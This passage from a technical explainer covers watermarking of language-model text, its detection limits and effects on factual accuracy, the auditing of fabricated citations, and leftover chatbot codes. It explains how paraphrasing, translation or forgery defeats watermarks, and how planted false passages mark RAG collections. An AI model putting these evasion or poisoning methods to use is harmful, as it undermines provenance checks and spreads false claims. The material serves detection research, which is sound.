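| Trained model states low confidence | 48.1% | 41.6% |

Searching every time lowered accuracy on two of the five datasets, probably because poor search results replaced answers the model could already give correctly. The untrained model rarely wrote the marker, so prompting alone did not make the marker a useful trigger.

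Customers of a closed model usually can't train it this way, but they can check a sample of its answers and correct the scores. If only 60 of 100 sentences marked 0.9 are true, a score of 0.9 is corrected to 0.6. This doesn't change the order of the scores, so it can't separate fabricated sentences from sound ones with the same score. Guo and colleagues tried two more elaborate corrections on the untrained model's scores. The ECE fell from 0.357 to 0.185 with one and 0.166 with the other, but more than half of the wrong answers still had a confidence above 0.5.

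## What watermarks prove and how they affect facts

A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in a text's word choices. The software that draws each token creates the pattern with a secret key, and anyone with the key can test for it later. The test addresses only one of the four questions, whether a machine wrote the text. Watermarks still matter to someone looking for fabrication because readers may take a detected mark as a warning about the content, and because some watermarks cause factual errors.

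### The green-list watermark

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, describe a watermark that favours a different random part of the vocabulary at each step:

1. Software uses the previous token, combined with the secret key, to start a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which contains a share γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
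3. The software adds a constant δ to the model's raw score for every green token.
4. It converts the scores to probabilities and draws the next token.

Adding δ multiplies the odds of a green token against a red one by e^δ, which is 7.4 when δ is 2. If the model gives "grey" and "overcast" a 50% chance each and only "grey" is green, the probability of "grey" rises to 88%. The lists change with the preceding word, so "overcast" may have the advantage elsewhere. A simpler version bans red tokens altogether, but then the model can't write "Obama" after "Barack" when "Obama" is red.

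To test a text, software with the key rebuilds the list for each position and counts the green tokens. It doesn't need the model. If G of T tokens are green, the test statistic is:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The z-score is the number of standard deviations by which the count of green tokens exceeds what chance would produce. At a threshold of z = 4, about 3 in 100,000 unmarked texts would give a false alarm. Kirchenbauer and colleagues tried the method on the open model OPT-1.3B with γ = 0.5 and δ = 2. In texts of 200 tokens, an average of 159.5 were green instead of the expected 100, and 98.4% of the texts exceeded the threshold.

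Repetition can make the calculation unreliable. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a person who writes "Barack Obama" thirty times adds thirty green tokens, all from a single coincidence. Counting each repeated pair only once fixes this.

### The SynthID-Text tournament

Google's watermark, SynthID-Text, chooses each token by a knockout tournament. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe the steps:

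1. Software combines the last four tokens with the secret key to produce a random seed.
2. The seed gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round of the tournament.
3. The software draws candidates from the model's own probabilities, eight of them for a tournament of three rounds. The same token may appear several times.
4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the token with the higher score for that round advances, and a random draw settles ties.
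5. The last remaining candidate becomes the next token.

The detector recalculates the scores and averages them over all tokens and rounds. Unmarked text should average about 0.5, and marked text somewhat higher. The experiments generally used 30 rounds. A literal tournament of that size would need over a billion candidates, so the software calculates the outcome probabilities directly.

With two candidates per match, the tournament leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on average. Suppose the model gives "grey" a probability of 0.6 and "overcast" 0.4, and the tournament has one round. Both candidates are "grey" with a probability of 0.36, and the pair is mixed with a probability of 0.48. If the key scores "grey" higher, "grey" wins every mixed pair and its probability becomes 0.84. If the key scores "overcast" higher, it is 0.36. If the scores are equal, it stays at 0.6. Equal scores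 are twice as common as either of the other cases, so the average is:

(0.84 + 0.36 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 4 = 0.6

With three candidates per match, the same calculation gives 0.588, so the watermark slightly changes how the model writes. Dathathri and colleagues call this version distortionary and the previous one non-distortionary. The distortionary version leaves a stronger mark but lowers the text's quality somewhat. Google uses the non-distortionary version in its Gemini chatbot.

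The average holds across many seeds, but a single seed always favours the same token. If the same four tokens occurred again, the same bias would return and could trap the model in a loop. The software therefore doesn't watermark a step if the four tokens before it have already been used as a seed in the same response.

### Why a short span cannot be judged

The z-score grows with the square root of the length. With γ = 0.5 and 70% green tokens, 400 tokens give:

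z = (280 − 200) / √100 = 8

For 20 tokens with the same share, z is (14 − 10) / √5 = 1.8, which roughly one in 27 unmarked texts would reach by chance. The next table shows how many tokens a text needs to reach z = 4 when γ is 0.5.

| Share of green tokens | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 16 |
| 80% | 45 |
| 70% | 100 |
| 60% | 400 |
| 55% | 1,600 |

A detector can identify a short text as watermarked if the watermark is strong and the model can choose freely among words. In one example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the green list contained only a quarter of the vocabulary, and 28 of 36 tokens were green instead of the expected nine, giving a z-score above 7. But fabricated spans are often much shorter. "Anna Reyes designed it" is about five tokens long, and with half the vocabulary on the green list (γ = 0.5), z would be only 2.2 even if all five were green.

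Testing the whole document doesn't locate a short marked span. Suppose someone pastes 40 marked tokens, 70% of them green, into a human text of 360 tokens. The 40 tokens alone have a z-score of 2.5, but the whole text has about 208 green tokens out of 400, so its z-score is 0.8.

SynthID-Text also needs long passages. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday (2026), in *Watermarks Without Verification*, tested its non-distortionary version on two open models, with a threshold that flagged 1% of unmarked texts. They detected 39% of marked prose at 200 tokens and 56% to 59% at 400. They used the simplest detector, a plain average of the scores, and a trained detector might do better.

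Both length and factual content limit a watermark. A watermark works by steering choices between acceptable words, and a fact often leaves no choice. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of the title of Newton's *Principia*, where only "Mathematica" can come next, so the watermark has no choice to steer. Kirchenbauer and colleagues' failures show the same pattern. An ice hockey report full of match times and statistics reached a z of only 2.4, and a quotation that the model had memorized scored −1.1.

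In the footbridge answer, a model given "12 May 1994" in passage A would have almost no choice of tokens for the date. The watermark is therefore weakest in the names, dates and numbers that a checker most needs to verify. An invented name can be an exception. With no evidence about the designer, the model could choose among thousands of names, so the tokens of "Anna Reyes" might carry more of the watermark than the correct date does. But two or three tokens are too few to measure, and models also choose words freely in harmless prose.

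### What a detected mark proves

If the key is secret and the threshold is strict, detecting a watermark is strong but not conclusive evidence that a particular company's system produced many of the words. An attacker who works out the pattern can imitate it, and Dathathri and colleagues list such forgery as a known weakness of these watermarks.

Detecting a watermark doesn't show that the system supplied the content. According to Anthropic, a translation by Claude carries the mark throughout because Claude chooses every word, although all the claims come from the original. The watermark also can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out that a press release drafted by a person could carry the mark after Claude cleans it up. Light proofreading may leave too few of Claude's words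 for the mark to be detected.

A watermark does not show whether text is true. If a council employee wrote the three sentences of the footbridge answer by hand, the text would have no watermark, but the designer it names would still be invented. Claude's translation of an accurate report would be watermarked even if it contained no errors.

A missing mark proves even less. The text may come from a person, another company's model or an open model that anyone can run without a watermark. Watermarked text may also be too short, too factual or too heavily edited for the mark to be detected. Edits can weaken or remove the mark without correcting any factual errors. Small edits usually leave it intact. Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculate that if every token was green to begin with, someone who knows the lists and changes 200 of 1,000 tokens in the most damaging way still leaves a z-score of 6.3.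 Paraphrasing with another model weakens the mark much more, and Nemecek and colleagues report from earlier studies that translation removes it.

### Who marks text and who can check it

Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024. Before the launch, Dathathri and colleagues compared users' ratings of nearly 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked responses. The thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. In a separate test on 3,000 questions, human raters found no difference in quality, including correctness. These are good tests of whether users notice a change but weaker tests of factual accuracy, because a user who asks when a footbridge opened may not know that the date is wrong.

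Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable form so that others can detect it. About 190 organizations, including Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic, have signed a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. The code accepts watermarks as one of several techniques and commits signatories to providing detection.

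Anthropic watermarks text with a version of SynthID-Text. It first announced the watermark for models released after 2 August 2026, but its *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now also lists older models, back to Claude Opus 3. The watermark applies worldwide, including to text that customers generate through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. For six of the older models, it may be unreliable when a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words.

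Few people can test for the watermark. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for organizations such as regulators, the police, news media, fact-checkers, researchers and schools, and for some companies that must check their own output. Others can apply for access. Stellman (2026) explains in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that AI companies tightly control their detectors and keys. Each company also has its own key, so a negative result from one detector doesn't rule out that another company's model wrote the text.

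Outsiders can't check how deployed watermarking systems are configured. Nemecek and colleagues argue that companies should disclose how strong their watermarks are and whether they turn them off when few next words are plausible. They also call for detectors that return a score instead of a verdict, and for matched outputs with and without the watermark, which outsiders need to measure whether it changes facts.

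### Watermarks in source documents

The owner of a document collection can also watermark the documents to find out whether someone else's RAG system is using them. *Ward* (2024) does this with a green-list watermark. Before publication, the owner has a model paraphrase each document and add the watermark as it writes. Later, the owner asks the suspected system questions that the documents answer and tests its replies for the watermark. Some green tokens appear in the replies because the system copies phrases from the passages it retrieves.

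One reply is usually too short to test, but the owner can pool many replies. If each reply copies 20 tokens and 70% of them are green, a single reply has a z-score of 1.8, while 20 replies about different documents give 400 tokens and a z-score of 8. The words must come from different passages, because repeated phrases would count only once. A positive result shows that text from the collection reached the system. Because the evidence comes from all the replies together, it can't show which passage supports a particular claim, though a source tag can help with that.

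*RAG-WM* (2025) hides the watermark in the content instead of the wording. The owner of a document collection uses a secret key to choose pairs of names and a relationship between them, then adds passages that state the relationship. A system that repeats the claim when asked has probably used the collection, since other sources are unlikely to contain it. For example, a transport archive might add a passage stating that the engineer of the Tarn Hill footbridge trained under the builder of a lighthouse, although the two never met.

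Such a mark can survive paraphrasing that would weaken a pattern in the wording, but it does so because the system repeats a false statement. A support checker would pass the claim about the lighthouse, since the retrieved passage states it, and a source tag on the claim would be valid. Ordinary users may also see the planted claim if their question retrieves it. An owner who marks documents this way adds errors that most of the methods described so far cannot catch.

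### Factual errors caused by the watermark

A watermark changes which words the model writes, so it could also change a date or a dose. Hastuti, Rajagede and colleagues (2025) studied medical texts in *Factuality beyond coherence* and found that watermarked text could stay fluent while its facts changed. According to Ye, Hu and colleagues (2026) in *Invisible Ink, Visible Lies*, accuracy could fall more than coherence, but the study did not separate errors caused by the watermark from those the model would have made anyway.

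Ye and colleagues tried to separate them with a paired design. They built 1,000 questions from Wikipedia passages, with 250 each on numbers, dates, identifiers such as names and codes, and descriptive facts. A model answered each question twice from the same passage, once with a watermark and once without. The other settings were identical. The main measure is the net loss of accuracy:

net loss = (answers that changed from right to wrong − answers that changed from wrong to right) / all answers

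Numbers, dates and identifiers were scored using rules that accepted different formats, and people checked a sample. Answers that left out a required fact also counted as wrong, so not every loss in accuracy is due to fabrication.

The researchers adjusted each watermark until its detector caught a chosen share of marked texts while flagging 1% of unmarked ones. The table gives the net loss for Llama-3.1-8B in percentage points, with both of the researchers' fixes applied in the last column.

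| Watermark | 50% detected | 90% detected | 98% detected | 90% detected, with fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 2.1 | 12.9 | 22.3 | 0.9 |
| SWEET, a green list used only where the model is uncertain | 2.3 | 15.0 | 23.1 | 1.0 |
| GumbelSoft | 2.0 | 8.3 | 18.2 | 0.8 |
| DiPmark | 0.7 | 6.8 | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Gumbel-Max | 0.6 | 3.7 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| SynthID-style | 0.5 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 0.4 |

Results for Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-14B were similar. With the green list, numbers and dates suffered most.

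SWEET's poor result is surprising because SWEET leaves a token unmarked when the model is nearly certain of it, which should protect facts. Ye and colleagues found that many tokens in names, dates and numbers were above SWEET's uncertainty threshold, so SWEET still watermarked them. For example, the model can be undecided between several ways of writing a date even when the passage allows only one correct date.

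Fluency doesn't reveal these errors. In one example, a passage cited Doe v. Smith as a legal precedent, but the SynthID-style answer called the case "Doe v. Smithson". The answer with the wrong name was the more predictable of the two, based on the model's probabilities.

### Two ways a watermark can change a fact

Ye and colleagues propose that a watermark can introduce factual errors in two ways. It can directly change the token that states the fact, or it can change earlier words, which then lead the model to depart from the passage. In their illustration, the watermark replaces "meeting" with "session", and the model then gives the date as May 21 instead of May 12.

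A calculation shows how the direct effect works for a green list. Suppose a model gives the right date a probability of 0.9 and a wrong one 0.1, and δ is 2. If only the wrong date is green, its probability rises to 45%. If only the right date is green, the wrong one falls to 1.5%. If both have the same colour, nothing changes. With γ = 0.5, the average probability of an error is:

0.25 × 45% + 0.25 × 1.5% + 0.5 × 10% ≈ 17%

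The watermark key favours right and wrong dates equally often, but errors still become more common because a wrong date with a probability of 10% can rise by up to 90 percentage points and fall by at most 10.

To measure the indirect effect, the researchers switched the watermark off at the tokens that state facts, left it on elsewhere, and measured the model's attention to the supporting words in the passage. Attention fell as the watermark on the earlier text grew stronger. It was also lower when the same question came second or third in the prompt instead of first, but position mattered much less without a watermark. Lower attention alone doesn't prove that the model used the passage less.

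Each of the two fixes addresses one of the two mechanisms. One stops the watermark from changing the scores of tokens in the passage's names, dates, numbers and similar facts. With the green list, this fix cut the loss from 12.9 to 2.4 points. Under the published formula, a wrong token that is not in the passage could still receive the bonus, so the fix should work best when the competing tokens also come from the passage.

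The other fix increases the model's attention to the supporting words, and adding it reduced the loss to 0.9 points. For the SynthID-style watermark, the loss fell from 2.7 to 0.9 and then to 0.4. These gains support the idea that lost attention causes some of the errors. However, more attention to the supporting words might also help an unmarked model, and the comparison does not show by how much. Customers of a closed model can't apply either fix, because both require control over how the model generates text.

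### A study that found almost no effect

Nemecek and colleagues got a much more reassuring result for SynthID-Text. They generated three versions of each answer: one with the watermark, one without it from the same random seed, and one without it from a different seed. The two unwatermarked versions show how much ordinary answers differ, and a difference has to be larger than that to count as an effect of the watermark.

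The evaluation used 500 open-ended questions and 364 programming problems, with ten attempts at each problem. The table shows the results for code and two measures of prose. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model seems to be choosing between at each step. Similarity measures how close two answers are in meaning, with 1 being identical.

| | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
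|---|---|---|
| Change in perplexity with the watermark | −0.3% | −0.3% |
| Change in perplexity with a new seed | 0.0% | +1.5% |
| Similarity of marked and unmarked answers | 0.946 | 0.927 |
| Similarity of two unmarked answers | 0.945 | 0.928 |
| Marked programs that passed their tests | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Unmarked programs that passed their tests | 61.4% | 63.8% |

A model that compared marked and unmarked prose answers rated most pairs as ties. The marked answers' overall win rate was 0.501 for Gemma and 0.515 for Llama, where 0.5 means no preference. The watermark therefore affected prose no more than a new random seed did. On code, it lowered Llama's score by 3.1 percentage points, a statistically significant drop, but did not lower Gemma's. The detector was barely better than chance on code, with an AUROC of 0.55 for Gemma and 0.57 for Llama. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were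 identical with and without the watermark.

The two studies measured different things. Perplexity, preference and similarity are poor at detecting a single wrong fact. If an answer about the footbridge changed "12 May" to "21 May", its perplexity and general meaning would hardly change, and a judge that compared only the two answers might not notice. The open-ended questions also had no accompanying passage that established the right answer. The result on prose therefore doesn't contradict a loss of two or three points in factual accuracy. The programming test is closer to a test of facts, because one wrong token can make a program fail, and it showed a small loss on one model.

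The watermarks also differed in strength. Nemecek and colleagues used the default non-distortionary version and detected 56% to 59% of texts at 400 tokens. Ye and colleagues reached detection rates of 90% and 98% on answers of at most 300 tokens, although short factual answers should be harder to mark than open-ended prose. They do not state their SynthID configuration, but these rates suggest a distortionary one, unless their detector was much better.

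The green-list watermark greatly increased perplexity to reach the same target. Without a watermark, perplexity was 1.45, so the model had almost no choice of token at most steps. With the green list, it was 3.0 at 50% detection and 13.0 at 90%. Some of the marked text contained visible errors such as "glucrose" and "milligrm". The loss of 12.9 points therefore comes from forcing a strong watermark into text where the model had few alternative tokens. A provider that accepts weak detection on factual passages, as Anthropic appears to do, should lose much less.

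### Why a watermark that preserves probabilities would lose accuracy

In theory, the non-distortionary version of SynthID-Text shouldn't reduce accuracy on average. The model in the earlier example gives a wrong date a probability of 10%. In a one-round tournament with two candidates, this becomes 19% if the key scores the wrong date higher, 1% if it scores the right date higher and 10% if the scores are equal. The average is still 10%, compared with 17% for the green list.

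Ye and colleagues argue that a watermark can change individual word choices even if it preserves the probabilities. This explains why some right answers become wrong, but just as many wrong answers should become right, so it doesn't explain a net loss of accuracy. Drift caused by earlier words doesn't explain a net loss either, because an unmarked model writes "session" instead of "meeting" just as often.

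The marked and unmarked models both drew tokens at random with the same settings, a temperature of 0.7 and a choice limited to the 40 most likely tokens and to 90% of the total probability. If the unmarked model had instead always chosen its most probable token, the marked model's random draws alone could have caused the loss. The settings also penalized repeated words and banned any repeated run of three tokens. These rules can make exact copying harder and may have reduced the right token's lead over its competitors, but they applied to both models.

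The baseline was still a single random run, with no second unmarked run to show how much answers vary without a watermark. That variation is substantial. With another watermark designed to preserve probabilities, 7.1% of answers changed from right to wrong and 3.5% from wrong to right, a net loss of 3.6 points. Taking the difference cancels ordinary variation on average, but not in every sample. With 1,000 pairs, those figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about 1.6 to 5.6 points. The published interval of 3.1 to 3.9 is too narrow unless it also uses repeated runs that the paper does not describe.

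The SynthID-style result is unlikely to be due to chance alone. At 90% detection, the loss was 2.7 points on Llama, 2.9 on Mistral and 2.4 on Qwen, each measured against the model's own baseline. On all three models, the loss also grew with the strength of the watermark.

A distortionary configuration would explain both the losses and the high detection rates. The losses could also come from using a single key. In theory, probabilities stay unchanged on average over many keys, but a real system may use one key for every answer. If many answers contain the same four words before a date, such as "The bridge opened on", the same seed will favour the same tokens each time. One key could then slightly worsen results on a given set of questions, and another could slightly improve them. This might also explain the 3.1 points that Llama lost on code, where the watermark was non-distortionary by design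 and a new seed had no comparable effect.

Repeating both experiments with many keys would test this. If the losses averaged to zero, they would reflect the choice of key. If they remained, either the software does not preserve the probabilities as the theory requires, or the configuration was distortionary. Running Ye and colleagues' questions a second time without a watermark would also show how large a net change ordinary sampling can produce.

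## Checking references and leftover software codes in finished documents

A teacher marking a dissertation or an editor reading a submitted paper can look up the references and search for codes that chatbots leave in copied answers, even without the prompt, the retrieved passages or a watermark key. A reference is easier to check than most claims because it names a specific publication, and a reader can find out whether that publication exists.

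### The procedure

Checking a reference takes four steps:

1. Resolve the identifier. Many references include a DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, or the number of a preprint on the server arXiv. The checker looks up which work it belongs to.
2. Compare the title, authors, venue and year with that record. They must all match the same record, because each could be right for a different paper.
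3. If the identifier is missing, fails or leads to another work, search for the title in indexes such as Crossref, OpenAlex or Semantic Scholar, and compare the details again.
4. Have a person examine every reference that still does not match, and decide.

Software often compares titles with this formula:

similarity = 100 × (1 − edits / length of the longer title)

"Edits" is the smallest number of characters to insert, delete or replace to turn one title into the other. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, counts a score of 85 or more as a match and 50 to 85 as a partial match. Different papers can still score as a match. For example, the invented titles "Vibration tests on the Tarn Hill footbridge" and "Corrosion tests on the Tarn Hill footbridge" differ by five characters out of 43 and score 88. İlter therefore also requires each important word of five or more letters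 in the cited title to have a close counterpart in the record. If the second title is cited and the record has the first, "corrosion" has no close counterpart, so the titles don't match.

A failed lookup is not evidence of fabrication. İlter records "not found" only if every search finished, and "not checked" if any search failed. During the audit, one index blocked automated requests and another search service stopped partway through. Even a completed search can miss a real work, since indexes often omit theses, workshop papers and technical reports.

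### Why a working link is not enough

The detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the papers accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and found 100 fabricated citations in 53 of them. Three to five reviewers had read each paper. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, gave each citation a main and a secondary type of failure:

| Type of failure | Main | Secondary |
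|---|---|---|
| Everything is invented | 66 | 1 |
| Real and invented details are mixed | 27 | 3 |
| The identifier belongs to a different paper | 4 | 29 |
| A placeholder was never filled in | 2 | 4 |
| The title is plausible but no paper has it | 1 | 63 |

In 33 of the 100 citations, the identifier led to a real but different paper. One citation was to "Efficient few-shot learning with EFL" by Alex Wang and four others, but its arXiv number belongs to a paper with a different title and authors. Such a link would pass the URL test that Feldman and colleagues used. Two citations contained obvious placeholders, and one listed the author as "Firstname Lastname", so the reviewers evidently had not read the reference lists closely.

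Ansari emphasizes that all 100 citations combined several kinds of failure. The method made this almost inevitable, because each citation received two codes and a wholly invented citation nearly always has an invented title. Ansari was also the only coder and had no way to find citations that GPTZero had missed.

İlter uses the term "chimeric" for references that combine details from real publications into one that does not exist. One example cites a long paper by Lin, Chen and Liu on ContrastiveMix, a method for understanding spoken language. The real ContrastiveMix paper is a short one by Do, Lee and Hwang about searching across languages. Another gives the correct arXiv number for a paper on Self-Refine but lists invented authors and adds "with GPT-4" to the title. Anyone who looked up that number would find a paper on the right subject and might not notice the difference.

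A fabricated reference can have a real title. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) reports 30 fabricated references in computing education research, 17 of which had a real title with at least some invented authors. One gave the correct title, conference and DOI for a paper on AI code generation but named three prominent researchers who had not written it, so only checking the author list would have exposed it.

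Finding the same reference in another paper doesn't prove that the work exists either. One of the fabricated NeurIPS citations, about mapping scenes with depth cameras, also appeared in the first version of an earlier preprint, whose authors later corrected the citation. Ansari suggests that a language model learned it from the preprint, though a person could also have copied it.

A wrong identifier is not always evidence that a chatbot wrote the text. Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing page describes a flaw in the site's editing software that led many editors to cite irrelevant medical articles between 2018 and 2023. For example, a paper on rat livers was cited in a list of Disney television films.

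### How accurate the automatic checkers are

Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detector*, tested a free checker on the AtomGPT website with the same 100 NeurIPS citations. A language model extracts the details of each citation, and software looks for the closest paper in Semantic Scholar. It then scores the match from 0 to 100:

score = 0.60 × title + 0.25 × authors + 0.15 × venue

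The tool labels a citation "verified" if it scores 80 or above, "partial" from 60 to 79 and "likely hallucinated" below 60. It labeled 66 of the fabricated citations "likely hallucinated", 28 "partial" and 6 "verified". The detection rate is therefore 94% if partial matches count as detections and 66% if they do not.

The tool gives too much weight to the title. Fabricated citations often had convincing titles, with an average title score of 94 in the middle group, but their authors rarely matched, with an average author score of 8. An exact title alone contributes 60 points, so the tool can never label such a citation "likely hallucinated", even if every author is wrong. When the tool can't extract the authors or venue, it uses the title score instead. A citation with an exact title, one correct author out of three and no venue then scores 60 + 8.3 + 15 = 83.3 and passes as verified. Two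 of the six missed citations had this score.

The test included no genuine references, so it didn't measure how often the tool wrongly flags them. A tool that flagged every reference would have scored 100%. Some of the 94 detections may have been failed lookups, because a citation scores zero when Semantic Scholar returns nothing, even if the service is only overloaded.

In *CITECHECK*, Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) collected 982 genuine physics references. They left 356 unchanged and used GPT-4o-mini to introduce errors into 300 and turn the other 326 into invented works. Their system, CiteCheck, searches several indexes for the closest real publication. A language model then compares the reference with that record and scores the agreement from 0 to 10. The team chose the score boundaries between the three classes using 190 references and tested the system on the other 792. The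 table gives the F1 for each class and the overall accuracy.

| Checker | Correct references | Real works with errors | Invented works | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteCheck | 0.861 | 0.817 | 0.983 | 88.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, web search and 27 examples | 0.778 | 0.766 | 0.943 | 83.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, web search | 0.775 | 0.743 | 0.916 | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, no search | 0.657 | 0.582 | 0.821 | 70.1% |

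Web search helped every model the team tested. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved the most, from 55.6% to 78.7% accuracy. The hardest task was distinguishing correct references from references to real works that contained small errors, since a missing author may be a mistake or just an abbreviation.

The score of 0.983 for invented works probably overstates how well CiteCheck would do on real papers. GPT-4o-mini invented each work by changing the title, authors, year and identifier together, which makes these references easier to detect than chimeric ones. Invented works also made up a third of the test references, far more than in a typical bibliography, so a larger share of the flags would be false alarms in real use.

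Ali and Elawady (2026), in *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, propose a three-stage method for checking dissertation references that needs only an ordinary chatbot. The chatbot first checks whether every reference in the bibliography exists, then compares the authors, year, venue and pages with the record. In the third stage, which takes more work, the chatbot or the examiner checks whether a sample of the sources supports the claims that cite them. Ali and Elawady recommend having a person review any reference that fails instead of rejecting it automatically.

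Ali and Elawady tested the first two stages on 100 references from student dissertations, including ten to invented works and ten to real works with altered details. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all ten invented works, and Gemini Flash 3.5 flagged nine, missing one whose title closely resembled that of a real publication. With only ten cases, even a perfect result is compatible with a true detection rate of about 70%. They report only that Claude caught "several" of the altered references, and they don't give the number of false alarms among the 80 sound ones.

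### A 17% rate that came from the audit software

False alarms can distort an estimate of how common fabrication is. In January 2026, İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models led to no identifiable work. İlter rechecked the data after a reader asked how this figure fitted the paper's own breakdown of failures, and withdrew the result in the second version, from November 2026.

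The first audit had extracted citations from PDF files, and most of the apparent fabrications came from that step. İlter traced all 939 flagged citations back to the files from which the authors had produced their papers:

| What the flagged citation was | Number |
|---|---|
| A real work, confirmed automatically | 652 |
| A real work with a wrong identifier, a web page or similar source, or a reference that İlter could not check | 42 |
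| A reference that İlter reviewed by hand and did not find to be fabricated | 37 |
| Text with no matching reference in the source files | 208 |

Three faults account for most of these errors:

- **Damaged identifiers.** When the PDF software dropped the space after a DOI, the audit program treated the next words as part of it. The lookup then failed. This happened in 116 of the 154 citations labelled as broken links, and another 33 had identifiers cut short, such as "10.48550/ar".
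- **Damaged titles.** Titles that had lost their spaces no longer matched the records. The largest group of flagged citations, 737 labelled as syntax errors, included 518 that the second audit confirmed as real works.
- **Text that was not a reference.** The 208 citations with no counterpart were probably pieces of tables, captions and broken lines.

The program had also extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers, although they contained 3,079 references, a third of the total. Nine of the 13 fabrications İlter eventually found were in those papers. None of the 939 flagged citations was a fabrication, so the first audit's precision and recall were both zero.

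For the second audit, İlter read 9,281 references directly from the source files. Leaving out 261 web pages, software packages and similar sources, and eight references with failed lookups, 9,012 remained:

| Result of the automatic check | References | Fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Title confirmed | 8,645 | Not reviewed |
| Real work with a wrong identifier | 41 | Not reviewed |
| Title partly matches a record | 277 | 8 |
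| Not found, or the identifier belongs to another work | 49 | 5 |

İlter reviewed the 326 references in the last two rows and judged nine to be chimeric and four to be probably fabricated. This gives a rate of 13/9,012, or 0.144%, less than a hundredth of the original figure. The 95% confidence interval is 0.08% to 0.25% if the references are independent, but 11 of the 13 came from two papers, so the real uncertainty is larger.

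Only five of the 49 most suspicious references, those that the software could not find or whose identifiers led elsewhere, were fabricated. The other eight fabrications had titles similar enough to a real work's to count as partial matches. Comparing authors helped less than the AtomGPT results suggest. Of the 67 references it flagged for having a similar title but different authors, only four were fabricated. Five of the chimeric references had titles so altered that the search could not find the real work, so there were no authors to compare.

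The new rate may also be too low. İlter compared authors only for the 326 doubtful references, so a reference with a real title and invented authors would have passed the automatic check. More than half of the fabrications that Denny and colleagues found were of this kind. İlter was also the only person who made the final judgments, with help from the AI model Claude. For 280 of them, İlter relied on the record already found and general knowledge of the literature, without a separate search.

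Denny and colleagues had a similar problem with false alarms. Automatic checks and a first round of manual coding left 464 suspicious references, of which only 30 turned out to be fabricated. They had earlier examined 828 references whose authors seemed not to match the publisher's records. In 229 cases, the printed reference was correct and the publisher's copy of it was faulty. In one copy, the surname "Chesñevar" had become "Ches nevar".

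Few references are fabricated, but the number appears to be growing. At the largest computing education conference in the study, the count rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of papers contained at least one. Neralla and colleagues cite an audit of biomedical research in which the share of affected papers rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026.

### Codes that chatbots leave in copied text

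When someone copies an answer from a chatbot, the links to its sources sometimes turn into visible codes. Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing page lists many that editors have found in articles and drafts:

| Code | Program |
|---|---|
| "turn0search0", with the last number rising through the text | ChatGPT |
| "oaicite", "contentReference" or "oai_citation" in place of a link | ChatGPT |
| "attributableIndex" with a pair of numbers after a sentence | ChatGPT |
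| "attached_file:1" or "web:1" after a sentence | Possibly Perplexity |
| "grok_card" after a citation | Grok |

Chatbots also add tracking parameters to links so websites can see where visitors came from. For example, ChatGPT may add "utm_source=openai", and Microsoft Copilot and Grok have their own versions. Gemini and Claude use such parameters less often.

The code "turn0search0" resembles the identifiers that OpenAI recommends for source tags. In the chat, software turns the code into a link, but readers of the copied text can't tell which page it referred to. The code suggests that the chatbot ran a search and cited a result, so the sentence containing it may well have a real source, though that source may not support the claim.

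These codes are strong evidence of origin because people have little reason to type them, except when writing about chatbots. They are weaker evidence of who wrote the surrounding text. A link with such a tracking parameter almost certainly came from ChatGPT, but a person may have written the paragraph and used ChatGPT only to find a source. On Wikipedia, readers can use the edit history to tell whether ChatGPT wrote the paragraph or only supplied the source.

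Like a watermark, the codes don't indicate whether the text is true. But a visible code suggests that nobody proofread the passage carefully, and someone who missed the code may not have checked the facts either. That is a good reason to look up the names, dates and references nearby, but not to assume they are wrong.

Text without leftover codes is no more reliable, because anyone can delete the codes in seconds and many chatbot answers never contain them. Wikipedia's page warns editors not to treat the signs themselves as the problem, since removing them leaves any false claims in place and makes the text harder to identify as chatbot output.

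### How Wikipedia uses these signs

Deleting a Wikipedia article normally requires a seven-day discussion, according to heise online's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*. In August 2025, editors adopted a faster procedure, G15, for unreviewed pages from language models. According to *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Policies*, written by volunteer editors, G15 applies when a page could plausibly have come only from a language model and editors can assume that no person reasonably reviewed it.

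Reports on the adoption of G15 described two kinds of evidence. One is text addressed to the chatbot's user, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on". The other is a reference to a nonexistent or unrelated work. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* gives the example of research on beetles cited in an article about computer science. G15 covers only the most objective signs. According to Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing page, other signs, such as promotional language and vague claims of importance, do not justify speedy deletion on their own.

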